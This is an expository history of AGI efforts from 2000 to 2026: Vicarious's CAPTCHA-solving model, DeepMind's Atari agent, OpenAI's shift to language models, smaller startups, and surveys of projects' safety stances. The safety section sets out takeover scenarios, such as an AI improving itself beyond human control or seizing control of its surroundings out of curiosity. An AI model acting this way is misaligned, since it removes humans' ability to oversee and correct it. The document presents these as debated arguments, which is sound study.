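An RCN describes a letter by its outline, separately from the colour and texture of its surface. The lowest level represents short pieces of line, which the next levels combine into corners and curves, and then into whole letters. Each piece can shift a little, so one model of the letter A covers many different As. Sideways connections between neighbouring pieces require them to shift in compatible ways, so that the outline can stretch and bend without breaking into fragments.

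To read a line of text, the program first works upwards from the edges in the image and proposes letters at various positions. It then works downwards to check whether each proposed letter would account for the edges. Finally, it selects the combination of letters that best explains the whole image. When letters overlap, this last step prevents a stroke that belongs to one letter from counting as evidence for another. The model can also separate a letter from its background, fill in a hidden part or draw new versions of a letter. Vicarious trained it on individual letters and did not need examples of every way they could overlap.

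The company tested the RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to tell people from computer programs. In October 2013 it announced a success rate of up to 90%, without publishing the method. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had by then received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. LeCun called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind" in a post forwarded to a Numenta mailing list. He objected that only spammers and security researchers cared about CAPTCHAs, and that a company could easily claim success on data it had chosen itself. George replied that CAPTCHAs contained many of the problems that make vision hard in general. He also released the 10,000 images behind the 90% figure and promised results on standard tests.

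A full paper appeared in the journal *Science* four years later. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model, without tuning for a particular style, solved 66.6% of the CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. A version tuned for one style reached up to 90%. Designers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1%. People solved 87.4% of the reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017). An answer counts only if every letter is right, so the scores are lower than the accuracy on single letters. The RCN got about 94.3% of letters right, which gives it about a 66% chance (0.943⁷) of reading seven in a row correctly.

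The RCN's main advantage was that it needed little data. It learned from five examples of each character, according to Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do*. According to the *Science* paper, a comparable deep network trained on about 50,000 times as many CAPTCHAs as the RCN. That network was more accurate, at 89.9%, but its accuracy fell to 38.4% when the researchers increased the space between letters by 15%, and to 7% when they increased it by 25%. The RCN coped well with the same change. On text in photographs, the RCN matched or slightly exceeded a deep network that had used about 300 times as much data.

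Deep learning was nevertheless more accurate from the start. *Multi-Digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA three years before the *Science* paper. The advantage of needing less data did not last. A later program from Lancaster University used a neural network trained first on artificial CAPTCHAs, which a computer can produce in any quantity. Refining it took only 500 genuine CAPTCHAs, according to Sophos, and the program took a twentieth of a second per image on a desktop computer.

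### From letters to warehouse robots

Vicarious was turning to robotics before the *Science* paper appeared. In July 2017 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla took part in a $50 million investment in the company, which Vicarious' *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* describes as "robotics-focused". According to its investor DCVC, Vicarious later rented out robots that picked and packed goods in warehouses and stacked them on pallets. This work was far narrower than human-like AI, but it suited a company that specialised in learning from few examples, since warehouses handle many different products.

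George played down fears of superintelligence in a 2015 *Washington Post* article, *Killer Robots?*, but in 2020 he and his colleague Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla were still presenting the RCN's principles as a step towards AGI. The Next Web (2020) said that a single good model of a scene should be able to name the objects, find their outlines and reason about hidden parts, while a deep-learning system could be trained for only one of these tasks. Individual large neural networks have since learned to do several of these tasks.

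In April 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious through its robotics subsidiary Intrinsic. Vicarious had raised $250 million since 2010, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), but Alphabet did not disclose the price, so it is unclear whether investors made a profit. Phoenix and most of the business joined Intrinsic, and George took a smaller research team to DeepMind. Import AI (2022), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, called the split "slightly strange" for a laboratory that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. George says that his team joined DeepMind to speed up progress towards AGI. In early 2023 Intrinsic laid off 40 people, nearly a fifth of its staff, according to Victor's *Alphabet Job Cuts Widen to Robotics Subsidiary*. It moved into Google in 2026, according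 to The American Bazaar.

### Why efficient learning stayed narrow

HTM, the RCN and Monty all learned quickly from little data, but none developed general ability. George's explanation, given to Axios in 2017, was that building systems modelled on the brain was a long-term process, and that much remained to be done before they could match what deep learning already did well.

When the mailing list discussed Vicarious in 2013, one member, Ian Danforth, warned that Numenta's method would need results at least as good as anyone else's on accepted tests. Hawkins replied that in the end there would be only one way to build intelligent machines, that it would use continuous learning and sparse patterns, and that "Time is on our side." So far he has been wrong, because the leading systems of 2026 came from a different method and do most of their learning before release. He could still be right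 about future machines, but his prediction is very hard to test because it has no deadline.

The structure that made Vicarious's model efficient may also explain why it was hard to extend beyond vision. Live Science quotes George as saying that evolution created a "scaffold" for the brain, and that Vicarious built the same structure into its model so that it would learn faster. The RCN's structure included the assumption that images contain objects with outlines and surfaces. A deep network has to learn this from examples, which is partly why it needs so many. But outlines are of little use for understanding a contract or planning a journey. To go beyond vision, Vicarious would have had to find out what other structure the brain uses and build that in too. Monty has a similar limit, because its models consist of features at locations, which suit physical objects such as mugs much better than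 arguments. A large neural network starts with fewer assumptions and needs more data, but much the same design works for text, images and computer code.

George saw the two approaches as compatible and said that neural networks could use similar built-in structure. He may be right that this would make them learn faster. The experiments show that the right assumptions can greatly reduce the data needed for one kind of task, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can find a set of assumptions that works for every kind.

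Lack of money is a less convincing excuse for Vicarious than for OpenCog. Vicarious raised about as much in twelve years as Cyc may have cost in four decades, although an unknown part of it went into robots. A much larger RCN might have done better. DeepMind is well placed to test this because it has employed George and part of his team since 2022 and has far more computing power than Vicarious ever had.

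## Startups built on learning agents, from 2010: DeepMind, OpenAI and their smaller rivals

In 2010, the year Vicarious began, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis had designed video games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and Legg had studied at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. According to Google DeepMind, they wanted to build general AI by combining machine learning with ideas from neuroscience and engineering. DeepMind concentrated on learning agents, which are programs that act, observe the results and gradually learn to earn more reward. By contrast, Lenat had written knowledge into his program by hand, and Hawkins had copied nerve cells.

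### DeepMind's early years

Most researchers at the time considered AGI an eccentric goal. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up how soon it might arrive to see how people reacted, and that many found such talk "completely bonkers".

DeepMind's first money came from outside the research establishment. *Book Review*, a post on the blog Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superintelligence. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same history, Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the company was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream.

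Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested. DeepMind had reportedly raised $50 million by the start of 2014, according to Sivadi's *Google Buys UK Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*. It had 50 to 75 employees, according to The Christian Post's *Google Buys DeepMind, a $500M Artificial Intelligence Firm*.

Thiel changed his mind at a turning point for the field. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, easily beat its competitors at recognising objects in photographs. Large technology companies began competing to hire the few people who understood deep learning, and DeepMind employed many of them.

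### The Atari experiment

DeepMind used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, as its test. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program called a deep Q-network (DQN). It received only the screen image, changes in the score, the list of possible joystick actions and a signal when the game ended. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this a major achievement because the program chose actions directly from the pixels, without a hand-made description of the objects on the screen.

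The network takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, so that it can see which way things are moving. For every possible action it estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. At first the estimates are random, and the training procedure improves them by comparing each one with a target:

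*target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen)*

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, an action earns 1 point, and the best estimate for the next screen is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had predicted 4, the procedure adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to 5.5. The target is partly a guess, but it includes one more real reward than the old prediction did. Over many steps, the predictions for earlier actions come to reflect the later rewards those actions led to.

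This method, Q-learning, was more than twenty years old, and researchers knew that it could become unstable when combined with a neural network. One reason is that successive frames are nearly identical. Another is that the agent's moves determine what it sees, so if it starts moving mostly left, it soon learns only about the left side of the screen. DeepMind reduced both problems with a technique from the early 1990s called experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames and trained on random batches of 32, so that each batch mixed many situations. It also made random moves to explore, all the time at first and a tenth of the time after the first million frames.

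DeepMind used the same network design and learning procedure for seven games, and trained a separate copy on each. The only setting it changed was for Space Invaders, where the agent saw every third frame instead of every fourth, because the timing of the lasers' blinking made them invisible at the usual interval.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN, if random = 0% and expert = 100% |
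|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program beat the human expert on three games and was far behind on three others, which Mnih and colleagues thought were harder because they required long-term strategy. It also outscored earlier learning programs on every game except Space Invaders, where a program with a hand-made object detector scored higher in its best game. The program had the advantage of more practice than the expert, having trained on 10 million frames, equivalent to at least 46 hours of play, while the expert had practised each game for about two hours.

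The experiment was still impressive evidence of generality, because nobody had written code to recognize a ball or a submarine. Unlike Vicarious, DeepMind had the network learn useful features. The network was also very small by later standards. Its published dimensions imply about 680,000 weights, so a small company could easily afford to run it.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that an improved version of the program from the first paper outperformed earlier methods on 43 of 49 games, and scored above 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half of them. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks. When the researchers switched off experience replay, performance fell severely. By 2020 another DeepMind program had surpassed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard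 set.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind showed its Atari player at a leading machine learning conference in December 2013, and Google confirmed its purchase of the company the following month. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports that the price was $400 million to $500 million. That is roughly $5 million to $10 million per employee for a company with no significant product. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, relayed a report that Google was largely buying talent and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself.

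Hassabis had been spending about half his time raising money, and disliked it. Google could pay the staff and credibly promised enough computing power, which the LessWrong *Book review* gives as the main reason he preferred it to Musk, who also tried to buy DeepMind. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) cites analysts who thought Google had offered better terms than Facebook, but the LessWrong review says Facebook offered more money. Both could be right if the analysts counted independence among the terms, since Hassabis also negotiated for autonomy and a board to oversee safety.

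DeepMind used Google's chips to build AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees by 2025 and develops the Gemini models. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the second author of the Atari paper, took over daily operations.

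### OpenAI's move to language models

Musk did not want Google to control AGI. In December 2015 he and Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, led a founding team of nine. Backers pledged $1 billion, but the non-profit received about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI's early projects were much like DeepMind's. In 2016 it released Universe, software that let an agent use games and websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that practice on a thousand different tasks would produce general ability, but agents learned too slowly, and it soon abandoned the project. One team trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. Another built OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 by playing the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself, and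 beat the world champions in April 2019.

The work that led to ChatGPT began as a side project. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the training data had no labels. This suggested that a program could pick up some of the meaning of a text just by learning to predict it. Radford's group then switched to the transformer, which Google researchers had published that summer. The first GPT model, from June 2018, learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little extra training on each of twelve language tasks, it beat the best previous result on nine.

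GPT had 117 million weights. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many, and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI moved more and more of its people and chips to language models and closed its robotics team. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Sutskever loved the respect OpenAI gave engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force.

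Models of this size cost far more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could sell shares in its future profits. The company capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the original investment for the first investors. Someone who invested $10 million could get back up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. It then built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, it was effectively no longer a small independent group. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the company into a public benefit corporation without the cap on profits, still under the non-profit's control.

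### Four smaller rivals

Other AGI startups of the same period also worked on learning agents or neural networks. Their histories help show which features of DeepMind and OpenAI were special and which were common at the time.

Marek Rosa, who had made his money from video games such as Space Engineers, put $10 million into **GoodAI**, a Prague company he announced in July 2015. A year later it had 30 researchers (AI Business, *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, 2016). GoodAI wanted agents to acquire skills gradually, using each one to learn the next. It later worked on a design in which many small identical units learn to communicate and solve problems together. In 2017 Rosa launched a challenge for outside researchers with a $5 million fund (Danaylov, *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, 2017). *Marek Rosa*, a 2022 interview, shows that he was still pursuing AGI and funding other people's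 research after OpenAI had trained GPT-3.

**NNAISENSE.** This company grew out of IDSIA under the deep-learning pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber; Legg had studied at the same institute. According to startup.ch, it started in 2014 and applied large neural networks to industrial inspection and control for customers including steel and glass producers. In October 2025 the German asset manager ACATIS (2025) announced that it had bought the whole company. NNAISENSE now develops a model of financial markets exclusively for ACATIS. The model uses technology from Alex Graves, another author of DeepMind's Atari paper.

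**Maluuba** began in Canada in 2010 and received early support from Velocity (Velocity, *Microsoft acquires AI startup Maluuba, advancing creation of literate machines*, 2017). It worked on reading comprehension and dialogue as a route to AGI (The Next Web, *Microsoft affirms commitment to AI with acquisition of deep learning startup Maluuba*, 2017). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised it. Microsoft bought the company in January 2017 for an undisclosed sum (Darrow, *Microsoft Buys Canadian Artificial Intelligence Startup for More Brainpower*, 2017) and made it part of Microsoft's research organisation. Microsoft planned to double the Montreal laboratory within two years (McGill University, *A boost for artificial-intelligence research in Montreal*, 2017).

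Harri Valpola founded **Curious AI** in Helsinki in 2015 to build AI with "a rich inner life" that could learn by trial and error, according to Finland.fi's *Curious Finnish startup researches third wave of AI*. Its investor Balderton emphasised its work on learning from unlabelled data. One of its methods trains a network to match the predictions of an average of its own recent versions, which lets it learn from unlabelled pictures. The company raised about €5.3 million, according to ONE's *The Curious AI Company*. Apple eventually bought it, according to DCVC's *Curious AI*.

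### What set DeepMind and OpenAI apart

Deep learning clearly helped, since neither Cyc nor Numenta's HTM gained as much from faster chips. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because NNAISENSE, Maluuba and Curious AI used it too. NNAISENSE is the most useful comparison because its founders came from the same laboratory as Legg and had decades of experience with neural networks and reinforcement learning. Yet it spent its early years on custom projects for industry. Voss's first company had also faced pressure to earn money from customers.

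Rich backers freed DeepMind and OpenAI from that pressure for a few years. Vicarious also had rich backers, including Musk, and over its lifetime raised about five times as much as DeepMind had before its sale. Money therefore mattered mainly when a company had a method that improved with more spending. GoodAI's $10 million and Curious AI's €5.3 million funded research for a while, but could not have paid for anything like GPT-3.

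Access to computing power separates the companies more sharply. Google gave DeepMind chips and considerable freedom to keep working on AGI. Microsoft bought Maluuba in 2017 but two years later made its large investment in OpenAI, an outside laboratory. Apple and ACATIS also had much more money than the startups they bought, but ACATIS used NNAISENSE for a narrower purpose. A rich owner was evidently not enough unless it also wanted to fund an expensive attempt at AGI.

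The willingness to drop early ideas explains OpenAI's rise better than it explains DeepMind's. OpenAI gave up Universe and robotics and committed itself to language models while there was still little evidence for them. DeepMind kept a wider range of projects, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks it fell behind for a while because, around 2019, it underestimated how much models would improve as they grew larger. The Millicosm review attributes DeepMind's later difficulties to a wide range of projects, such as weather prediction, that brought it little benefit, but calls the strategy reasonable because AGI might still require a new paradigm. DeepMind's breadth would be judged more favorably now if one of those projects had produced that paradigm.

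Six companies are too few to separate these causes properly, and luck played some part. DeepMind had two years to assemble a team of researchers before AlexNet made them scarce. A similar company founded in 2005 would probably have run out of money before AlexNet appeared.

### Were they dark horses?

DeepMind's history gives some support to people who expect the next breakthrough to come from an obscure group. In 2010 few researchers worked on neural networks, fewer still worked on AGI, and DeepMind combined the two. If asked then which organisations would dominate AI in 2026, leading professors would probably not have named a new London company backed by Thiel. Using neural networks with reinforcement learning was also out of favour. A backgammon program had done it with great success around 1992, but attempts to repeat this in chess and Go disappointed, and many researchers concluded that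 backgammon was a special case.

OpenAI surprised the field again, from a much stronger starting position. Google had invented the transformer and had far more money, data and chips, but OpenAI, with a fraction of Google's staff, saw sooner what the transformer could do. Google was unprepared when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It announced its own chatbot about ten weeks later, but the product was unreliable. An outsider can evidently beat the richest company in the field to an important product, even when that company published the key idea.

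There is a good case, however, that both companies were early members of a paradigm that was already emerging. AlexNet came from a university, and by late 2012 Thiel already thought DeepMind was too mainstream. DeepMind's Atari program combined published methods, and by the time the company presented the results, several of the world's richest technology companies and investors were competing to buy it. OpenAI was even less obscure, because it began with well-known deep-learning researchers and a billion-dollar pledge that newspapers reported around the world. Neither company stayed small for long, because the results that made them leaders required Google's and Microsoft's chips.

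The methods also support this second interpretation. DQN used a neural network and reinforcement learning, but it had no pre-training on text and needed little computing power. It was only partly within today's dominant paradigm, and it did not by itself develop into a general intelligence. DeepMind began as an outsider but remained a leading lab by adopting large language models. Reinforcement learning later returned as a second stage of training for these models, so DeepMind's original method supplied only part of the eventual solution.

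DeepMind and OpenAI are good evidence that a new organisation can become a leader within about a decade, but poor evidence that one could do so in secret or with a few computers. OpenAI published its first GPT model more than four years before ChatGPT, and its larger successors in between, so governments and competitors could have followed its progress throughout. They would have found it harder to recognise in 2018 that GPT was the project to follow, when OpenAI was still putting great effort into Dota 2 and a robot hand.

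## What the AGI projects of 2000 to 2020 said and did about safety

A project's safety stance is what it says and does about the risk that its own AGI would cause serious harm. DeepMind's founders treated their own future product as a possible danger when they asked Google for a board to oversee safety. Other founders thought such worries were mistaken, and many said nothing about them. The best record of these stances comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published in 2017 and 2020.

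### What the surveys found

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. Companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, while universities tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge. Companies were also more likely than universities to work on safety.

Three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey with a wider search. They started from Baum's list, older technical surveys, web searches, the field's journal and conference papers, and suggestions from readers. They also searched two new sources, Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They found 72 projects. They counted a project as active if it had shown any activity since the start of 2018, such as a blog post, whether or not it had made progress.

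They then read what each project had published and assigned it to one of four categories:

- **Active:** the project makes dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges the issue but makes no dedicated effort.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that the concerns are mistaken.
- **Unspecified:** the public evidence is too thin to judge.

A project that worked on safety counted as active even if it also dismissed other people's fears. The survey's entries for individual projects give the following totals by type of institution. OpenAI is in the last group because it was both a non-profit and a company.

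| Institution | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 10 | 4 | 19 | 42 |
| Universities | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Non-profits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed, government or none | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| All | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 72 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that university projects in particular had done relatively little about safety. The table only weakly supports this. About 45% of company projects were active or moderate, compared with 38% of university projects, but universities had a higher share of active projects (31% against 21%). There were only 13 university projects, so each one accounts for about eight percentage points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

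The survey also found that 38 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 that they wanted to advance knowledge. Only three named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged at least partly to companies. Nine had military connections, mostly through funding for basic research, but the survey found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Fifty-three had no more than about 15 full-time staff. Thirty-three had published at least some of their code as open source, which makes the field harder to oversee because anyone can continue the work.

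### How much the categories reveal

Projects were rated "active" on safety for very different reasons. DeepMind and OpenAI were collaborating on safety research. Cyc received the same rating because a partner company advertised that human experts could check its chains of reasoning. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, received it for describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable and reliable. Brain Simulator II was rated only "moderate", although its creator had written a book with a chapter on the threats from AGI.

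Fitzgerald and colleagues cite safety research or a dedicated safety team for about eight of the 18 projects they class as active on safety. These are DeepMind, OpenAI, GoodAI, the French robotics project FLOWERS and the four university projects. For the other ten, they rely mainly on how the project described its aims or its design. A fair estimate is therefore that about one AGI project in nine was visibly doing safety work in 2020, rather than one in four.

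The survey also missed some work. It lists AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent, as unspecified, although AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, had co-written a 2018 review of AGI safety with Everitt and Lea. *AGI Safety Literature Review* even discusses safety research based on AIXI. SingularityNET is also listed as unspecified, although Goertzel led both it and OpenCog, which the survey lists as active. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that some projects may have worked on safety in private, and that others may have appeared responsible while behaving recklessly.

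Therefore, not all of the 38 unspecified projects were careless. Half were in the smallest size class, about five staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. A hobby project with no safety policy is a minor concern if AGI requires a large organisation, but a serious one if a handful of people could build it.

Stated positions on safety changed little over time. Of the 33 projects that appear in both surveys, four changed category, all towards more engagement. Two of those changes corrected oversights in the first survey.

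### Projects that closed and projects nobody had noticed

Those 33 projects are 73% of Baum's original 45. At least seven of the 12 inactive projects were at universities, where a project often ended because its leader moved or retired. Microsoft had absorbed another, Maluuba. Fitzgerald and colleagues give a higher survival figure, 57 of 70, which includes projects that Baum had missed. That figure is probably too high, because projects that had disappeared by 2020 were much harder to find. Even 73% is generous, given the loose definition of "active". Uber AI Labs, for example, counted as active although Uber closed it in 2020.

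The second survey found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but were missing from Baum's list. These are especially relevant to the risk of a breakthrough by an unknown group. Six of them could not have been on the list because they had no public presence until later: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. They may have been hiding on purpose, or they may have been slow to set up a website. None of the six had more than about 15 staff in 2020. Three later showed some engagement with safety, about the same proportion as in the whole field.

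Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six more projects may have been invisible in 2020. This is best read as a minimum, since the method detects a hidden project only if it later goes public. The other 19 missed projects were not hidden, and the researchers found most of the projects new to the 2020 survey by searching Crunchbase and GitHub. Small AGI projects in this period were missed more often because they were obscure than because they were secret, and a more thorough search found many of the obscure ones.

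### The Singularity Institute and its dispute with Goertzel

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence changed its purpose because of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, helped to start the institute in 2000 to build AI. He came to believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe, and that researchers had to learn how to give it the right goals before building one.

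The institute moved away from building AGI gradually. In 2008 it and Goertzel's company Novamente helped fund the start of OpenCog, and Goertzel took the title of director of research. The institute dropped OpenCog after a change of leadership, and by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical work on AGI. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes it simply as a non-profit that studies AGI safety. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published research agendas on the mathematics of reliable agents. The institute acted on its beliefs more fully than any company did, but it had less to lose because it had no AI product or customers.

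Goertzel set out his disagreement in a 2010 essay, which is on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He had received messages from people who hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. He called the view behind them the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof that it is safe will very probably cause human extinction. He could not find a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four premises:

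1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift far away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. If that happens to an AGI without a provably friendly design, the result will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

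Goertzel found the first premise plausible but unproven. He doubted the second because human values have changed a great deal through history and have proved fairly robust. On the third, he accepted that rapid self-improvement was possible, but expected it only after an AGI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he thought progress to that level would be fairly gradual. On the fourth, he thought the odds would depend on features of the AGI that nobody could identify without experiments on early systems.

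He also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AGI safe. Such a proof would need a precise definition of safety, but human values are vague and keep changing. It would also depend on current physics, which scientists might revise. His design, GOLEM, was a possible route to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to build.

Goertzel instead proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then use what they learned to decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity. He agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he was more worried about malicious people using early versions. He also thought more people would die if AGI were delayed, since it could help cure diseases.

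The dispute is mainly about the third premise. If early AGIs are weak and improve slowly, studying them is a sensible way to learn about the danger, and a theory developed without them could easily address the wrong problems. But if they can improve very quickly, the experiment itself may cause the catastrophe. Goertzel offered little evidence for his confidence that progress would be gradual, but the institute had no practical alternative design. OpenCog never became a general intelligence, so its development could not settle the dispute.

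The two sides also disagreed about who should be allowed to do the research. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. It describes Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation, and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel preferred open code because he feared that large companies would concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their favour. Bostrom worried that open code would give every competitor the same starting point and so make the race to AGI tighter.

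### Founders who expected AGI to be safe

Jeff Hawkins of Numenta was one of the four leaders whose projects were "dismissive". In 2015 he wrote, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." He thought humanity's survival might depend on intelligent machines, which could help with energy, medicine and space travel. In his later book *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and that a model is like a map: "on its own it has no goals or drives". He believed a machine would want power only if its designers went out of their way to make it do so.

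Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects AGI to resemble the brain, has two objections to Hawkins's argument. First, people will want AGI to invent things and run factories, which takes planning and persistence, so developers will have to give it goals. Second, a goal that looks harmless can be dangerous. An AI driven by curiosity, for example, might try to take control of its surroundings so that nobody could leave it with nothing interesting to do. Hawkins's argument works well for a program that only recognises coffee mugs, but much less well for the uses he had in mind, such as exploring space, which a map cannot do by itself.

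The other three dismissive projects had different reasons. Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, thought more intelligence in the world would be good. Cerenaut, an Australian project, believed that talk of distant catastrophes distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Eray Özkural, who led a Turkish project called Omega, regarded the fear of AGI as a delusion that diverted research money.

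In a 2015 interview, Peter Voss said that AGI involved "risks and dangers" but would solve many of humanity's problems. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no dedicated safety work at his company AGI Innovations and listed it as moderate on safety.

**Richard Loosemore** is the hardest to classify. He led Susaro, a very small AGI company that promised to make it "virtually impossible" for its systems to become unfriendly. He also dismissed a class of doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. In a typical one, someone tells an AI to make people happy, and it forcibly drugs them all. Loosemore argued in 2014 that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to see that nobody had meant this.

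The usual reply is that understanding people's wishes is different from caring about them. Everitt and his co-authors explain this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A highly intelligent AI need not conclude that making paperclips is pointless just because people think so. Loosemore could still have been right about his own design if it made the AI's goals depend on its understanding of what people want. Susaro had released no code, so outsiders couldn't check this, but the survey still counted Susaro as active on safety.

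While at Vicarious, Dileep George played down fears of superintelligence. After he joined DeepMind, he argued in a podcast interview that AI would develop gradually and that people would notice problems and adapt. He still expected an approach other than LLMs to win eventually, and compared LLMs to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers.

Byrnes wrote a long answer to that interview. He agrees with George about much of the science, including that AGI will probably use something like the learning method of the human cortex, and he is also unenthusiastic about regulating large training runs. But unlike George, he wants researchers to work out how to give such an AI safe motives before they work out how to make it powerful. He does not expect research like George's to solve the problem of motives along the way, because George studies the cortex, and Byrnes thinks the brain's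 basic drives, such as hunger and the desire for company, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes also doubts that people will adapt in time, because societies leave many obvious problems unsolved for decades. He adds that a company could profit greatly from an AGI that did not care about people at all, just as slave owners profited from people who hated them. These are good reasons not to rely on adaptation alone, but they do not show that it will fail. Byrnes concedes that he cannot recall George ever discussing what would motivate an AGI, so he is partly answering views he has guessed at.

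### From statements to research

Marek Rosa's company GoodAI tried to involve outsiders. Its stated goal was to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible", though haste is one of the main reasons a developer might neglect safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a game-theory model of a race to build AGI. In the model, the danger grows when there are more competitors, when each strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's, and when they are closely matched, because doing slightly less safety work can then decide who wins.

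GoodAI devoted the second round of its General AI Challenge to this problem. The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 (GoodAI, *Round results*). GoodAI reported 59 entries and 194 registrations from 41 countries. The judges scored each entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria: impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty (GoodAI, *Solving the AI Race*). "Acceptance" meant how likely the people involved in the race were to agree to the idea.

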